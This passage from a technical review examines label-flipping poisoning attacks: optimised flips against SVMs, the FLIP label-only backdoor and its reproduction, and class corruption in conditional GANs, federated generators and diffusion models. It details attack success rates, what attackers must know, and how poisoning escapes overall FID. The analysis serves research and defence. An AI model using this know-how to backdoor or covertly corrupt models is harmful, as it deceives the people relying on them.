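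Under this formula, some flips increase the loss much more than others. An example with a score of 4 and the correct label $+1$ has a loss of 0, and flipping its label raises the loss to 5. An example close to the boundary, with a score of 0.2, has a loss of 0.8, and a flip raises it only to 1.2. Training can therefore reduce the loss much more by moving the boundary to suit the distant flipped example. All examples share that boundary, so a few distant flips can spoil the predictions for examples whose own labels are correct. This differs from the local majorities in the previous section, where the classifier could fit each group of pictures separately. Random flips fall on both sides of the boundary at all distances, so much of their effect on it cancels out.

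Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, chose their flips by rules of thumb. Xiao and colleagues instead approximated the two-level problem. They looked for labels that the clean classifier would regard as badly wrong but that a retrained classifier would fit easily. If $S'$ is the training set with altered labels, $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ are the classifiers trained on the clean and altered labels, and $g$ is a classifier's total penalty, they solved a relaxed version of

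$$\min_{S'}\ g(S',f_{S'})-g(S',f_S)$$

The first term accounts for how the victim's classifier changes when it is retrained, since flips that don't affect the retrained classifier are wasted. The problem no longer involves the test set, because Xiao and colleagues assume that a classifier that gets the original training labels wrong will also get new examples wrong.

They compared the optimised flips with three simpler strategies. The first flips labels at random. The second starts with the examples nearest the decision boundary, as a careless annotator might, and the third starts with those furthest from it, as a malicious annotator might when mislabelling obvious cases. The table gives test error on artificial two-dimensional data after each strategy flipped 20 of 100 training labels. Unlike the linear SVM, the RBF (radial basis function) SVM can learn a curved boundary.

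| True boundary and classifier | No flips, % | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear SVM | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight, RBF SVM | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved, linear SVM | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved, RBF SVM | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips added between 0.1 and 5.3 points of error, and optimised flips added between 20 and 36.

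On ten real datasets, Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the error reached 50%, the same as guessing. With 200 training examples and an RBF SVM, the average was 27% of labels for random flips, 63% for nearest first, 17% for furthest first and 11% for optimised flips. With a linear SVM, the averages were 27.5% for furthest first and 27.3% for optimised flips, and furthest first did better on four of the ten datasets. These linear results don't support their conclusion that optimised flips need the fewest labels with either kind of SVM. When the boundary has to be straight, the examples furthest from it seem to be about the best ones to mislabel, and optimisation adds little.

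These datasets are also very small. For the RBF SVM, the average share of labels that an optimised attack had to flip rose from 8.0% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300, so the figures can't be applied to datasets with tens of thousands of examples. On one dataset, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels was enough to reach 50% error, which suggests that the clean classifier was not much better than chance.

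This attack assumes that the attacker has every training example with its correct label and knows the type of SVM and its settings. Xiao and colleagues computed the flips for the SVM under attack, so their results don't show how well the same flips would work on another. They also adapted the method to attack a version of the SVM that Biggio and colleagues had designed to tolerate wrong labels. That version performed well despite random flips but still performed much worse under chosen ones.

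### A backdoor made only of labels

An attack that pushes error toward 50% is much easier to notice than a backdoor, but installing a backdoor usually means altering training images as well as labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can install one by changing labels alone. They call the attack FLIP. In terms of the two-level problem, the attacker now maximises

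$$\text{attack success rate}+\lambda\times\text{accuracy on clean images}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to staying inconspicuous. In most of their CIFAR-10 experiments the source class is trucks and the target class is deer, and the attack success rate is the share of truck test images with the trigger added that the model classifies as deer.

A model can learn to respond to a trigger pattern that appears in none of its training images, because training examples affect a model only through the small changes that each batch makes to its weights. If some set of labels on clean images produced the same changes as a batch of triggered images, the model would come out the same. FLIP searches for labels that approximate this effect. The attacker first trains a model on images that carry the trigger and records how its weights move, then looks for labels on the clean images that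 would move the weights in nearly the same way from the same starting points. Matching single training steps makes the problem tractable, which it was not when the attacker had to account for the victim's whole training run. The search scores the possible labels for each image, and the attacker flips the labels of the images for which a wrong label outscores the correct one by the most.

The match is never exact, so the victim's model drifts from the backdoored model's path. Jha and colleagues argue only that small mismatches should do limited harm if training is not too chaotic, so the effect has to be tested by experiment. The table gives results for ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole image. For comparison, the last two columns show results when the attacker labels randomly chosen trucks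 "deer".

| Labels flipped | FLIP: accuracy, % | FLIP: attack success, % | Random trucks: accuracy, % | Random trucks: attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 0.1 | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| 500 (1% of the training set) | 91.7 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7 | 99.4 | 91.0 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 23.0 |

Random flips and FLIP's flips reduce accuracy by about the same amount when the attacker changes the same number of labels. The 23.0% success rate for random flips probably reflects ordinary confusion between trucks and deer rather than a backdoor. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so calling 23% of them deer, with or without the trigger, would account for the 2.3-point drop in accuracy. Flips well short of a majority caused errors because these networks trained until they reproduced nearly all of their labels. Random flips reached 94.9% only when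 the attacker relabeled all 5,000 trucks, which reduced accuracy to 83.0%. FLIP reached 99.8% with 1,500 flips, and most of the test trucks changed class because of the trigger. By the same reasoning, ordinary confusion accounts for at most about 25 points of that rate, unless other classes improved and hid some of the loss.

FLIP doesn't need to flip a majority of the source class. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) counted where its 1,500 flips fall. With trucks as the source class and deer as the target, 1,297 flips are on truck images, about 26% of that class, and 1,209 flips assign the label "deer". The method doesn't force this concentration, since it can give any image any wrong label.

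Jha and colleagues tested whether FLIP picks trucks that look a little like the trigger. They relabelled the 1,500 trucks whose pixels overlap most with the wave pattern, which gave 32.0%, not much better than random choice. Their measurements of the training process suggest that the flips work in combination. For most of the first pass through the data, the relabelled batches moved the weights much as clean batches would have. After about 200 batches, the direction changed abruptly and aligned with that of the backdoored model. What makes a particular truck useful to the attack is still unclear.

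FLIP's success depends heavily on the trigger. With the Turner trigger, a small patch of black and white pixels in each of the four corners, 300 flips gave an attack success rate of 95.3%. With a trigger of three recoloured pixels, 1,500 flips gave only 29.9%. Jha and colleagues count this as FLIP's one failure. The trigger may have had no effect at all, because accuracy fell by 3.6 points in that experiment, enough to account for the whole 29.9%. Success also depends on the dataset, and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with more classes, it levelled off at 57.0% with the wave pattern.

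### The 2026 reproduction

Dey and Islam reran the attack in a study of defences. Jha and colleagues had already found that one of those defences, SPECTRE, blocks it. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flipped labels, Dey and Islam's ResNet-32 classified an average of 99.73% of triggered trucks as deer over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 89.9%.

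With the Turner trigger they got 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. They explain that they put the patch in one corner, while the published result used all four. Their clean accuracy was close to the published figure (89.94% against 89.91%), so the training itself doesn't seem to be at fault. Jha and colleagues used four corners so that the trigger would survive random cropping during training. One corner could plausibly be much weaker for that reason, but only a four-corner run could confirm it. The low figure comes from a single run with a different trigger, so it is weak evidence against the original claim, though it suggests that the attack can depend on details of the trigger that look minor.

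For trucks and deer, Dey and Islam used the labels that Jha and colleagues had released. The match therefore confirms that those labels install a backdoor in a freshly trained model, but not that someone else could produce such labels. Their experiments on three other class pairs do test this, because they generated those labels themselves. The backdoored models classified 94.7% of triggered dogs as cats, 94.4% of triggered cats as dogs and 99.4% of triggered cars as trucks. A model trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so a little of the 94.7% is ordinary error.

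### What the attacker must know, and which models the flips work on

To use FLIP, the attacker has to know the trigger, have the training images, and be able to train models on them. The attacker also needs a way to put the trigger on images after the victim deploys the model, which the SVM attack doesn't require. Jha and colleagues estimate that a basic version of FLIP takes just under one hour on a graphics processor.

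The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's starting weights or the order of the training examples. The type of network turns out to matter less than one might expect. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flips and the wave pattern:

| Victim's network | Labels designed on the same network, % | Labels designed on another network, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 99.8 | 95.2 (from ResNet-18) |
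| ResNet-18 | 82.4 | 98.0 (from ResNet-32) |
| VGG-19 | 69.5 | 63.0 (from ResNet-32) |

ResNet-18 was more vulnerable to labels designed on ResNet-32 than to labels designed on itself, so matching the two networks exactly does not guarantee the strongest attack. VGG-19, a much larger network of an older design, resisted both sets of labels better. The attack transferred least well to a vision transformer, a different kind of network, where its success rate was 40.2%. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet, and only its last layer was retrained on the flipped labels. Jha and colleagues infer from these results that the flips exploit a relation between the images and the trigger, and depend only weakly on the model used to find them.

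Access to the images matters much more. When the attacker had only part of the victim's training set and again flipped 1,500 labels, the success rate fell from 98.5% with 80% of the images to 92.4% with 60%, 74.1% with 40% and 21.8% with 20%, which is about what random flips achieve. A lone worker in crowdsourced labelling sees only a small part of the dataset and would therefore have little chance of installing this backdoor, though a large group working together would have a much better chance.

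A company that labels its data with someone else's model gives that model's owner access to all the images. In this arrangement, called knowledge distillation, a teacher model assigns each image a probability for every class, and a student model trains on those probabilities. People had considered distillation safe from backdoors because an ordinary backdoored teacher doesn't pass on its hidden response to a trigger. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, such a teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, but its student did so only 0.2% of the time. The teacher had labelled clean images normally, so the student had nothing to learn the trigger from. When they used the FLIP method to design the probabilities instead, a student with the same architecture, ResNet-18, responded 98.7% of the time.

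Attackers who can contribute images as well as labels can generate mislabelled examples instead of searching for existing pictures. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for a malicious participant in federated learning by altering the training of a conditional GAN so that it generates source-class images when given the target label.

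## How flipped labels mix classes in a conditional generator

The attacker in *PoiCGAN* has to alter how a conditional GAN trains to make it generate source-class images for the target label. Flipped labels can have the same effect on a GAN that trains in the ordinary way. Training pushes the generator to match the images that carry each label, so if some of those images belong to another class, matching them means generating that class too.

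### Why the discriminator accepts a dog labelled "cat"

A conditional GAN's discriminator gives each pair of picture and label a score $D$, near 1 if the pair looks like training data and near 0 if it looks like the generator's output. Suppose picture $x$ with label $t$ turns up with density $r$ in the training data and density $g$ in the generator's output. Under the original GAN objective, the discriminator's average payoff for that pair is

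$$r\log D + g\log(1-D)$$

This is highest where $r/D = g/(1-D)$, so the best possible discriminator gives the score

$$D(x,t)=\frac{r(x,t)}{r(x,t)+g(x,t)}$$

The generator trains to raise the discriminator's scores for its own pictures, so it produces more of any picture-label pair that is more common in the data than in its output, and fewer of any pair that is less common. It stops adjusting only when $g=r$ for every pair, at which point every score is 0.5. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* applies this argument to noisy labels. The argument doesn't depend on a picture's true class, because the discriminator receives only the dataset's label.

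In the opening example, 1,000 cats and 200 dogs are labeled "cat". The table gives the best discriminator's scores against four generators, assuming that generated cats and dogs look exactly like real ones.

| "Cat" requests that produce a dog | Score of a dog labelled "cat" | Score of a cat labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

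Training moves the generator away from drawing only cats for the label "cat", even though that is what the user wants. The data contains dogs labelled "cat" and the output of such a generator does not, so the discriminator gives a dog labelled "cat" a perfect score, and training pushes the generator to draw dogs. Once dogs make up more than one in six of its "cat" images, they score worse than cats, and training pushes the generator to draw fewer of them.

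If flips depend only on an image's true class, the general result follows from the transition matrix $T$. Let $\Pi_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the dataset. Class $i$ then contributes $\Pi_i T_{it}\,p(x\mid i)$ to the density of pictures labelled $t$, and dividing by the label's total frequency gives

$$p(x\mid \text{label } t)=\sum_i w_i\,p(x\mid i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\Pi_i T_{it}}{\sum_k \Pi_k T_{kt}}$$

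The weights $w_i$ are a row of the reverse matrix. A diffusion model trained on the same labels learns the same mixture, although it has no discriminator.

When some dog pictures in the training data are relabelled "cat", a conditional generator given the label "cat" produces a mixture of whole pictures, some showing a cat and others a dog. It can still produce hybrids, because small changes in its random input change the picture gradually, and some inputs fall between those that give cats and those that give dogs. If an attacker chooses which dogs to relabel, the generated dogs should resemble the chosen ones. For example, relabelling only black poodles would put black poodles, and no other dogs, among the generator's cats.

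The derivation doesn't depend on how the label enters the discriminator, so any design that learns the training pairs well enough should lead to the same mixture. Shah and Ghosh suggest that projection discriminators are particularly sensitive to flipped labels because they tie the score so closely to the label. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (2018) introduced that design and reported much better pictures on ImageNet. But by the derivation, a projection discriminator would be more sensitive only to the extent that it learns the training pairs better.

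### How closely trained GANs follow the mixture

The derivation assumes perfect training and unlimited data. Thekumparampil and colleagues trained ordinary conditional GANs on data with symmetric label flips, then used a classifier trained on clean labels to count how many generated pictures showed the requested class. The Inception Score in the last column measures the quality and variety of the pictures, but not whether they show the requested class. Higher scores are better.

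| Labels flipped | Correct class predicted by the mixture, % | Measured on MNIST, % | Measured on CIFAR-10, % | Inception Score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 8.13 |
| 20% | 80 | 76.5 | 50.7 | 7.91 |
| 40% | 60 | 57.0 | 34.0 | 7.75 |
| 60% | 40 | 37.5 | 14.8 | 7.68 |
| 80% | 20 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 7.60 |

The MNIST generator's results are within four percentage points of the prediction at every flip rate. The CIFAR-10 generator does worse than predicted. Without flips, 75.1% of its pictures pass as the requested class, so 60% flips should leave about 30%, but the measured figure is half that. Symmetric flips make the sets of pictures under different labels resemble each other. At 80% flips, the pictures labelled "cat" are 20% cats and about 9% each other class, so a generator can ignore the label and still match the training data fairly well. That is probably why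 the label has almost no effect on the CIFAR-10 generator at this rate. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* also reports that heavy noise makes it hard for a generator to associate pictures with labels.

Asymmetric flips leave the sets of images under each label distinct, and in this case the mixture also predicts the results well on CIFAR-10. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* uses the same pattern of flips as Na and colleagues. The label "automobile" then covers all the automobiles and some trucks, while "truck" still covers only trucks. Calculating the mixture for all ten labels gives a predicted share of correct pictures, which can be compared with the share measured for a GAN with a projection discriminator.

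| Flip rate in the affected classes | Predicted, % | Measured, % | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.3 | 85.1 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 87.1 | 77.3 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 70.8 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 73.6 | 66.3 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.88 |

The ratio hardly changes. About a tenth of the pictures fail for reasons unrelated to the flip rate, such as poor drawing, and the remaining failures come from the mixture of classes.

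The auxiliary-classifier GAN, a common design, doesn't reproduce the mix of classes under each label. Its discriminator scores only whether a picture looks real, and a separate classifier rewards the generator for pictures that match the requested label. If 70% of cats and dogs have swapped labels, that classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a dog picture and only 0.3 for a cat picture, so the generator scores highest on requests for "cat" by drawing only dogs. In the experiment, these requests produced 13.4% cats and 83.9% dogs, although the training images labelled "cat" were 30% cats and 70% dogs. A projection GAN trained on the same labels produced 35.6% cats and 55.9% dogs.

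The same tendency helps as long as the correct label is the most common one for each class. When the experimenters gave 70% of the images a random label, about 37% of all labels were still correct. The auxiliary-classifier GAN drew the requested class 86.7% of the time, against 23.2% for the projection GAN. The two also differed in other parts of their design, so not all of the gap is due to the classifier. An auxiliary-classifier GAN is therefore more like the classifiers in the earlier sections, which tolerate flipped labels up to a threshold, whereas in an ordinary conditional GAN even a small share of flips produces a matching share of wrong pictures.

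### Why overall scores hardly change

In Thekumparampil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of correct pictures fell from 75.1% to 11.7% while the Inception Score lost only half a point. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen by proving that the score is the product of two factors, which measure how much pictures differ between requested classes and how much the depicted class varies within a single request. With a perfect classifier and ten equally common classes, a correct generator has factors of 10 and 1, and a generator that ignores the request has factors of 1 and 10, so both score 10.

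FID misses a corrupted class when it is computed on all images together. Suppose users request $C$ classes equally often, and a share $\beta$ of the requests for the target class produce the source class instead. If the two classes have average features $\mu_t$ and $\mu_s$, the average for the target class moves by $\beta(\mu_s-\mu_t)$, but the average for all images moves by only $\beta(\mu_s-\mu_t)/C$. FID squares this shift, so with ten classes the part of the score that depends on averages is a hundred times smaller for all images than for the target class alone. The covariance part also changes little, because the images already included both classes.

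The asymmetric experiments confirm this without federated training. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 90%, the projection GAN's FID stayed between 10.7 and 11.4, while its class-wise FID rose from 26.3 to 39.1. For the auxiliary-classifier GAN, FID stayed at about 11 and class-wise FID rose from 28.3 to 62.6.

With real labelling errors, a generator trained on worse labels can even have the better FID. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* also compares GANs trained on 50,000 correctly labelled clothing pictures from Clothing-1M with GANs trained on a million pictures with noisy labels. The projection GAN's FID was better on the noisy set (9.4 against 12.0), presumably because a million pictures show more of what clothes look like. Its classification accuracy score was worse (48.6% against 53.9%), so choosing by FID alone would mean picking the generator that more often draws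 the wrong garment.

Measures that include the label need more data or a different calculation. Class-wise FID requires enough clean pictures of each class, and the experimenters could not use it on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, because 500 pictures per class were too few. DeVries and colleagues instead attach a numerical code for the label to each picture's features and compute a single Fréchet distance on the combination. If dogs appear under "cat", the relation between features and labels changes, which changes the covariance. This method takes little more computation than ordinary FID, and it also works when the condition is a caption or a set of object positions.

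### Setting β in federated training

Most of these experiments flip labels at random in one dataset. Shah and Ghosh, in a preprint of August 2026, ask how far a few malicious participants, or clients, can corrupt one class of a generator through federated training. Three numbers describe the attack: the share $\alpha$ of clients that are malicious, the probability $p$ that such a client flips a given source-class image, and the factor $r$ by which it multiplies the weight of those images in its own training. With $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ for the frequencies of the source and target classes, the flipped images add

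$$\Delta=\alpha\,p\,r\,\Pi_s$$

to the material under the target label, and the mixture weight is

$$\beta=\frac{\Delta}{\Pi_t+\Delta}$$

When the classes are balanced, their frequencies cancel. If 5 of 50 clients are malicious and flip every source-class image they hold, $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=1$. Without extra weight, $\beta=0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, so one in eleven requests for the target class should produce the source class. If each flipped image counts five times, $\beta=0.5/1.5$, or about 0.33, so one in three requests should.

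This formula treats the clients' data as a single pool, but the server averages trained networks, which gives the same result only when each client's training changes its copy slightly. The formula also seems to overstate the effect of the extra weight in Shah and Ghosh's procedure. Their malicious client divides its total penalty by the sum of its weights, so giving some images more influence reduces the influence of the rest. With ten balanced classes, the 5 malicious clients would reach a $\beta$ of about 0.27 rather than the formula's 0.33. When all 50 clients are malicious, both calculations give 0.83.

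### Results for cats and dogs

Shah and Ghosh tested one class pair on each of three datasets. They relabeled 3s as 2s on FEMNIST, 3s as 8s on MNIST, and cats as dogs on CIFAR-10. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer. The table lists the two CIFAR-10 attacks already described, with 5 and 50 malicious clients, alongside the other attacks that used fivefold weight.

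| Malicious clients of 50 | β | Overall FID | FID of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 54.6 | 124.8 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 55.2 | 134.6 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.83, the FID of "dog" is 2.5 times its clean value, while overall FID is 6.5% higher. This is the study's clearest finding, and it agrees with the non-federated results.

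Target-class FID grows much closer to linearly than quadratically in $\beta$, at least up to 0.67, although Shah and Ghosh describe the growth as roughly quadratic. Extrapolating from the first attacked row gives 109.8 at $\beta=0.67$ for a straight line and 161.2 for a quadratic. The measured value is 113.5. The curve steepens beyond that point, but even at 0.83 the FID is well below the 219 that a quadratic would give.

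Mixing classes can explain why FID grows linearly. Suppose each class forms a tight cluster of features. Replacing a share $\beta$ of dogs with cats moves the average by $\beta(\mu_s-\mu_t)$, which adds $\beta^2\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2$ to FID. Splitting the pictures into two clusters also increases their spread, which adds $\beta(1-\beta)\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2$. The sum is $\beta\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2$, which is linear in $\beta$. FID grows quadratically only when $\beta$ is small and the classes overlap heavily.

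Shah and Ghosh's figures do not fit their explanation for the small rise in overall FID, which is that the target class's change is diluted across all $C$ classes. If that were the reason, the overall rise would be 1/10 of the target-class rise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/62 on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes. With 50 malicious clients, it is 1/33 on MNIST, 1/27 on CIFAR-10 and 1/34 on FEMNIST, so something other than the number of classes must affect it. The source class may be one cause. When every client relabels every cat, no training picture is labelled "cat", and requests for cats may produce almost anything. Shah and Ghosh report no separate FID for the source class, and they judged the classes outside the source-target pair by eye.

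They also don't count how many requests for "dog" produced a cat, which would have tested the formula for $\beta$ directly.

### Two predictions about distance

For theory, Shah and Ghosh use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution accounts for pictures drawn from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\text{the average of }\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\text{ over pictures } x \text{ drawn from } P$$

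Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the true source and target classes, and let $\tilde P_t=(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s$ be what the generator learns for the target label. One lemma concerns the distance from the source class to the corrupted class, which ought to shrink as the attack succeeds:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,\tilde P_t)\approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_t)-\beta\,\chi^2$$

The other concerns the distance from the true target class to the corrupted one, which a defender might monitor:

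$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\chi^2$$

In both expressions, $\chi^2=\int (P_s-P_t)^2/P_t\,dx$ measures how distinct the two classes are. Both follow from writing $\tilde P_t=P_t(1+z)$ with $z=\beta(P_s/P_t-1)$ and using $\log(1+z)\approx z-z^2/2$. The average of $z$ over source pictures is $\beta\chi^2$. Its average over target pictures is exactly zero, because the corrupted class has too much of some pictures and equally too little of others, so only the squared term remains. For small $\beta$, the damage therefore grows in proportion to $\beta$ and the warning sign in proportion to $\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.01$, the warning sign is 200 times smaller than the damage. Shah and Ghosh conclude that the attack is effective yet hard to detect.

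The algebra is correct, but the approximation needs $z$ to be small. If a photograph is 1,000 times as likely to appear among cats as among dogs, the approximation fails for that photograph once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.001. Most photographs of cats are probably at least that distinctive. When two classes don't overlap, the distance from the true target class is exactly $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. The attacker's advantage then disappears. At $\beta=0.09$, anyone who looks at a hundred images from the "dog" class will find about nine cats.

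Shah and Ghosh add that an attacker could do better by relabelling several source classes at once. For a fixed $\beta$, this lowers $\chi^2$ between the contaminating pictures and the target class, which weakens the warning sign. They call this a strictly stronger attack but do not test it. It would suit an attacker who only wants wrong pictures. If the attacker wants dogs to come out as cats, however, splitting the flips between cats and an unrelated class would roughly halve both the pull toward cats and the warning sign.

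### What the distance estimates show

To test the lemmas, Shah and Ghosh estimated both distances from generated pictures. They described each picture by its pattern of edge directions and used a formula based on how near each picture's closest neighbours are. These are their estimates of the distance from the true target class to the corrupted one on CIFAR-10:

| Malicious clients of 50 | Ordinary weight: β | Ordinary weight: distance | Fivefold weight: β | Fivefold weight: distance |
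|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 54.3 | 0.33 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 32.8 | 0.50 | 54.9 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 55.8 | 0.71 | 60.3 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 114.6 | 0.83 | 109.6 |

They describe this growth as approximately quadratic, but neither curve fits that description. With fivefold weight, the distance jumps to 47.2 by $\beta=0.33$ and is only 58.9 at 0.75, where a quadratic through the earlier value would have reached about 240. With ordinary weight, the distance is about the same at 0.33 as at 0.09, although a quadratic would have grown more than thirteenfold. It does rise steeply again as the number of malicious clients approaches 50.

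The distance doesn't depend on $\beta$ in the way the theory requires, either. Two attacks with the same $\beta$ should leave the same mixture, and Shah and Ghosh report that they give similar distances, but at $\beta=0.5$ the table lists 114.6 for one and 54.9 for the other. The estimates agree much better when the attacks have equal numbers of malicious clients, particularly at 25 and 50, as though the fivefold weight made little difference. The distance from the source class also follows the number of malicious clients more closely than $\beta$. With fivefold weight, it falls from 305.3 to 168.8 by a fairly steady amount for each additional malicious client, so its fall is far from steady in $\beta$.

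A more basic problem is that the estimates are too large. Since $\tilde P_t$ contains $(1-\beta)P_t$, the ratio $P_t/\tilde P_t$ can't exceed $1/(1-\beta)$, so the KL divergence can't exceed $-\log(1-\beta)$. This is a special case of a bound that *On w-mixtures* (2017) proves for pairs of mixtures. The limit is 1.8 at $\beta=0.83$, where the estimate is 109.6, and 0.1 at $\beta=0.09$, where the estimate is 54.3. Describing pictures by their edges can't account for the excess, because throwing away detail can't increase a KL divergence.

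So either the generators learned something quite different from the mixture, or the estimator is badly off. The estimator multiplies an average log ratio of neighbour distances by the number of features. With 500 features, pictures whose neighbours were 10% further away would add about 48 to the estimate. Two generators trained separately might well differ that much without any attack, which would explain the jump from 0.5 to around 50 as soon as 5 clients turn malicious. Comparing two clean generators from different training runs would test this.

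Results on the three datasets also agree more closely than expected. In all 20 attacks, the CIFAR-10 distance from the true target class is between 1.36 and 1.47 times the FEMNIST distance. With ordinary weight, the estimates dip at 10, 20 and 40 malicious clients on all three datasets. Shah and Ghosh attribute the differences in scale to how varied the pictures in each dataset are, but this doesn't explain why models trained separately on handwriting and on photographs would show the same irregularities. The three sets of estimates therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

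The FID figures are therefore the better evidence that label flips in federated training corrupt one class and leave the overall score almost unchanged. The distance estimates add little support for the lemmas.

### How many malicious clients an attack needs

A $\beta$ of 0.83 required every client to be malicious, which leaves no honest participant to harm. Without extra weight, $\beta$ would be only 0.5 even if every client were malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticises federated attack research for assuming that an attacker can compromise up to 25% of clients. Its own experiments use at most 1%, because breaking into many devices and keeping control of them is difficult. With balanced classes, compromising 1% of clients gives a $\beta$ of 0.01, or 0.05 with fivefold weight. With that weight, about one "dog" request in 21 would produce a cat.

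Attackers can more easily control a larger share of clients where anyone can register. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares breaking into real clients with adding fake ones, at an assumed cost of \$100 and \$1 each. In a system with 3,400 honest clients, 378 fake ones are enough for a 10% share. The paper tests attacks on a model's overall accuracy and doesn't involve image generators, but a fake client that flips labels would need only some pictures of cats. Shah and Ghosh's setup, in which 50 clients all take part in every round, looks more like a consortium of institutions, where even 5 malicious members would be a serious failure of vetting.

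The attack is also easier when the target class is rare. This effect doesn't appear in the balanced case because $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ cancel. By Shah and Ghosh's formula, if the source class is ten times as common as the target class, 1% of clients with fivefold weight give a $\beta$ of 0.33, the same as 10% of clients in the balanced case.

All of these figures are for training in which nobody checks the clients' updates. Shah and Ghosh's server averages whatever the clients return, with no robust averaging, anomaly detection or scoring of contributions. They describe the malicious updates as indistinguishable from honest ones, but they didn't test this with a detector. With ten classes, a defender who doesn't know the flipped class pair could check the FID of each class separately, which takes ten scores, instead of monitoring all 90 ordered pairs as they argue is necessary. The server would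 need clean reference pictures of every class, which it may not have in federated training.

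## How flipped labels act inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained on flipped labels learns the same mixture as a conditional GAN. But it builds each picture in a series of steps (18 in the experiments of Na and colleagues), and the flipped labels affect some steps more than others.

### The score and the denoiser

Each training step takes a picture from the dataset and adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to every pixel. The network receives the noisy picture $x$, the noise level and the label $t$, and is trained to output the original, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its output and the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, so the output with the lowest average penalty is the average of those originals, weighted by how likely each one is. $D(x,t,\sigma)$ denotes this average.

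This average also determines the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises its probability fastest. If $p_\sigma(x\mid t)$ is the density of noisy pictures with label $t$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x\mid t)=\frac{D(x,t,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves slightly toward $D$ while lowering $\sigma$. At high noise, almost any picture with the label could be the original, so $D$ is a blurry average of all of them. At low noise, only originals that closely resemble the current picture contribute to $D$.

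### Na and colleagues' theorem

With flipped labels, the possible originals behind a noisy "cat" include mislabelled dogs. The network's output for "cat" is therefore an average of the output suited to cats and the output suited to dogs. Theorem 1 of Na and colleagues states this for scores. Let $w_i$ be the share of pictures labelled $t$ that belong to class $i$, as in the previous section. The noise doesn't depend on the label, so noisy pictures follow the same mixture as clean ones:

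$$p_\sigma(x\mid \text{label } t)=\sum_i w_i\,p_\sigma(x\mid i)$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x\mid \text{label } t)=\sum_i \omega_i\,\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x\mid i),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{w_i\,p_\sigma(x\mid i)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_\sigma(x\mid k)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, $\omega_i$ is the probability that the original belongs to class $i$, given the label and the noisy picture. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They change with the picture and the noise level, while the shares $w_i$ are fixed.

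The theorem assumes that flips depend only on an image's class. If an attacker chooses which dogs to relabel, the same algebra holds with the score of the chosen dogs in place of the score of all dogs.

### Two classes at +1 and −1

Suppose a picture is a single number, every cat is +1, every dog is −1, and 20% of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs. The weight of the dog class under the label "cat" is then

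$$\omega_{\text{dog}}=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\,e^{2x/\sigma^2}}$$

| Noise σ | Dog weight when the noisy picture is at +1 | Dog weight when it is at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
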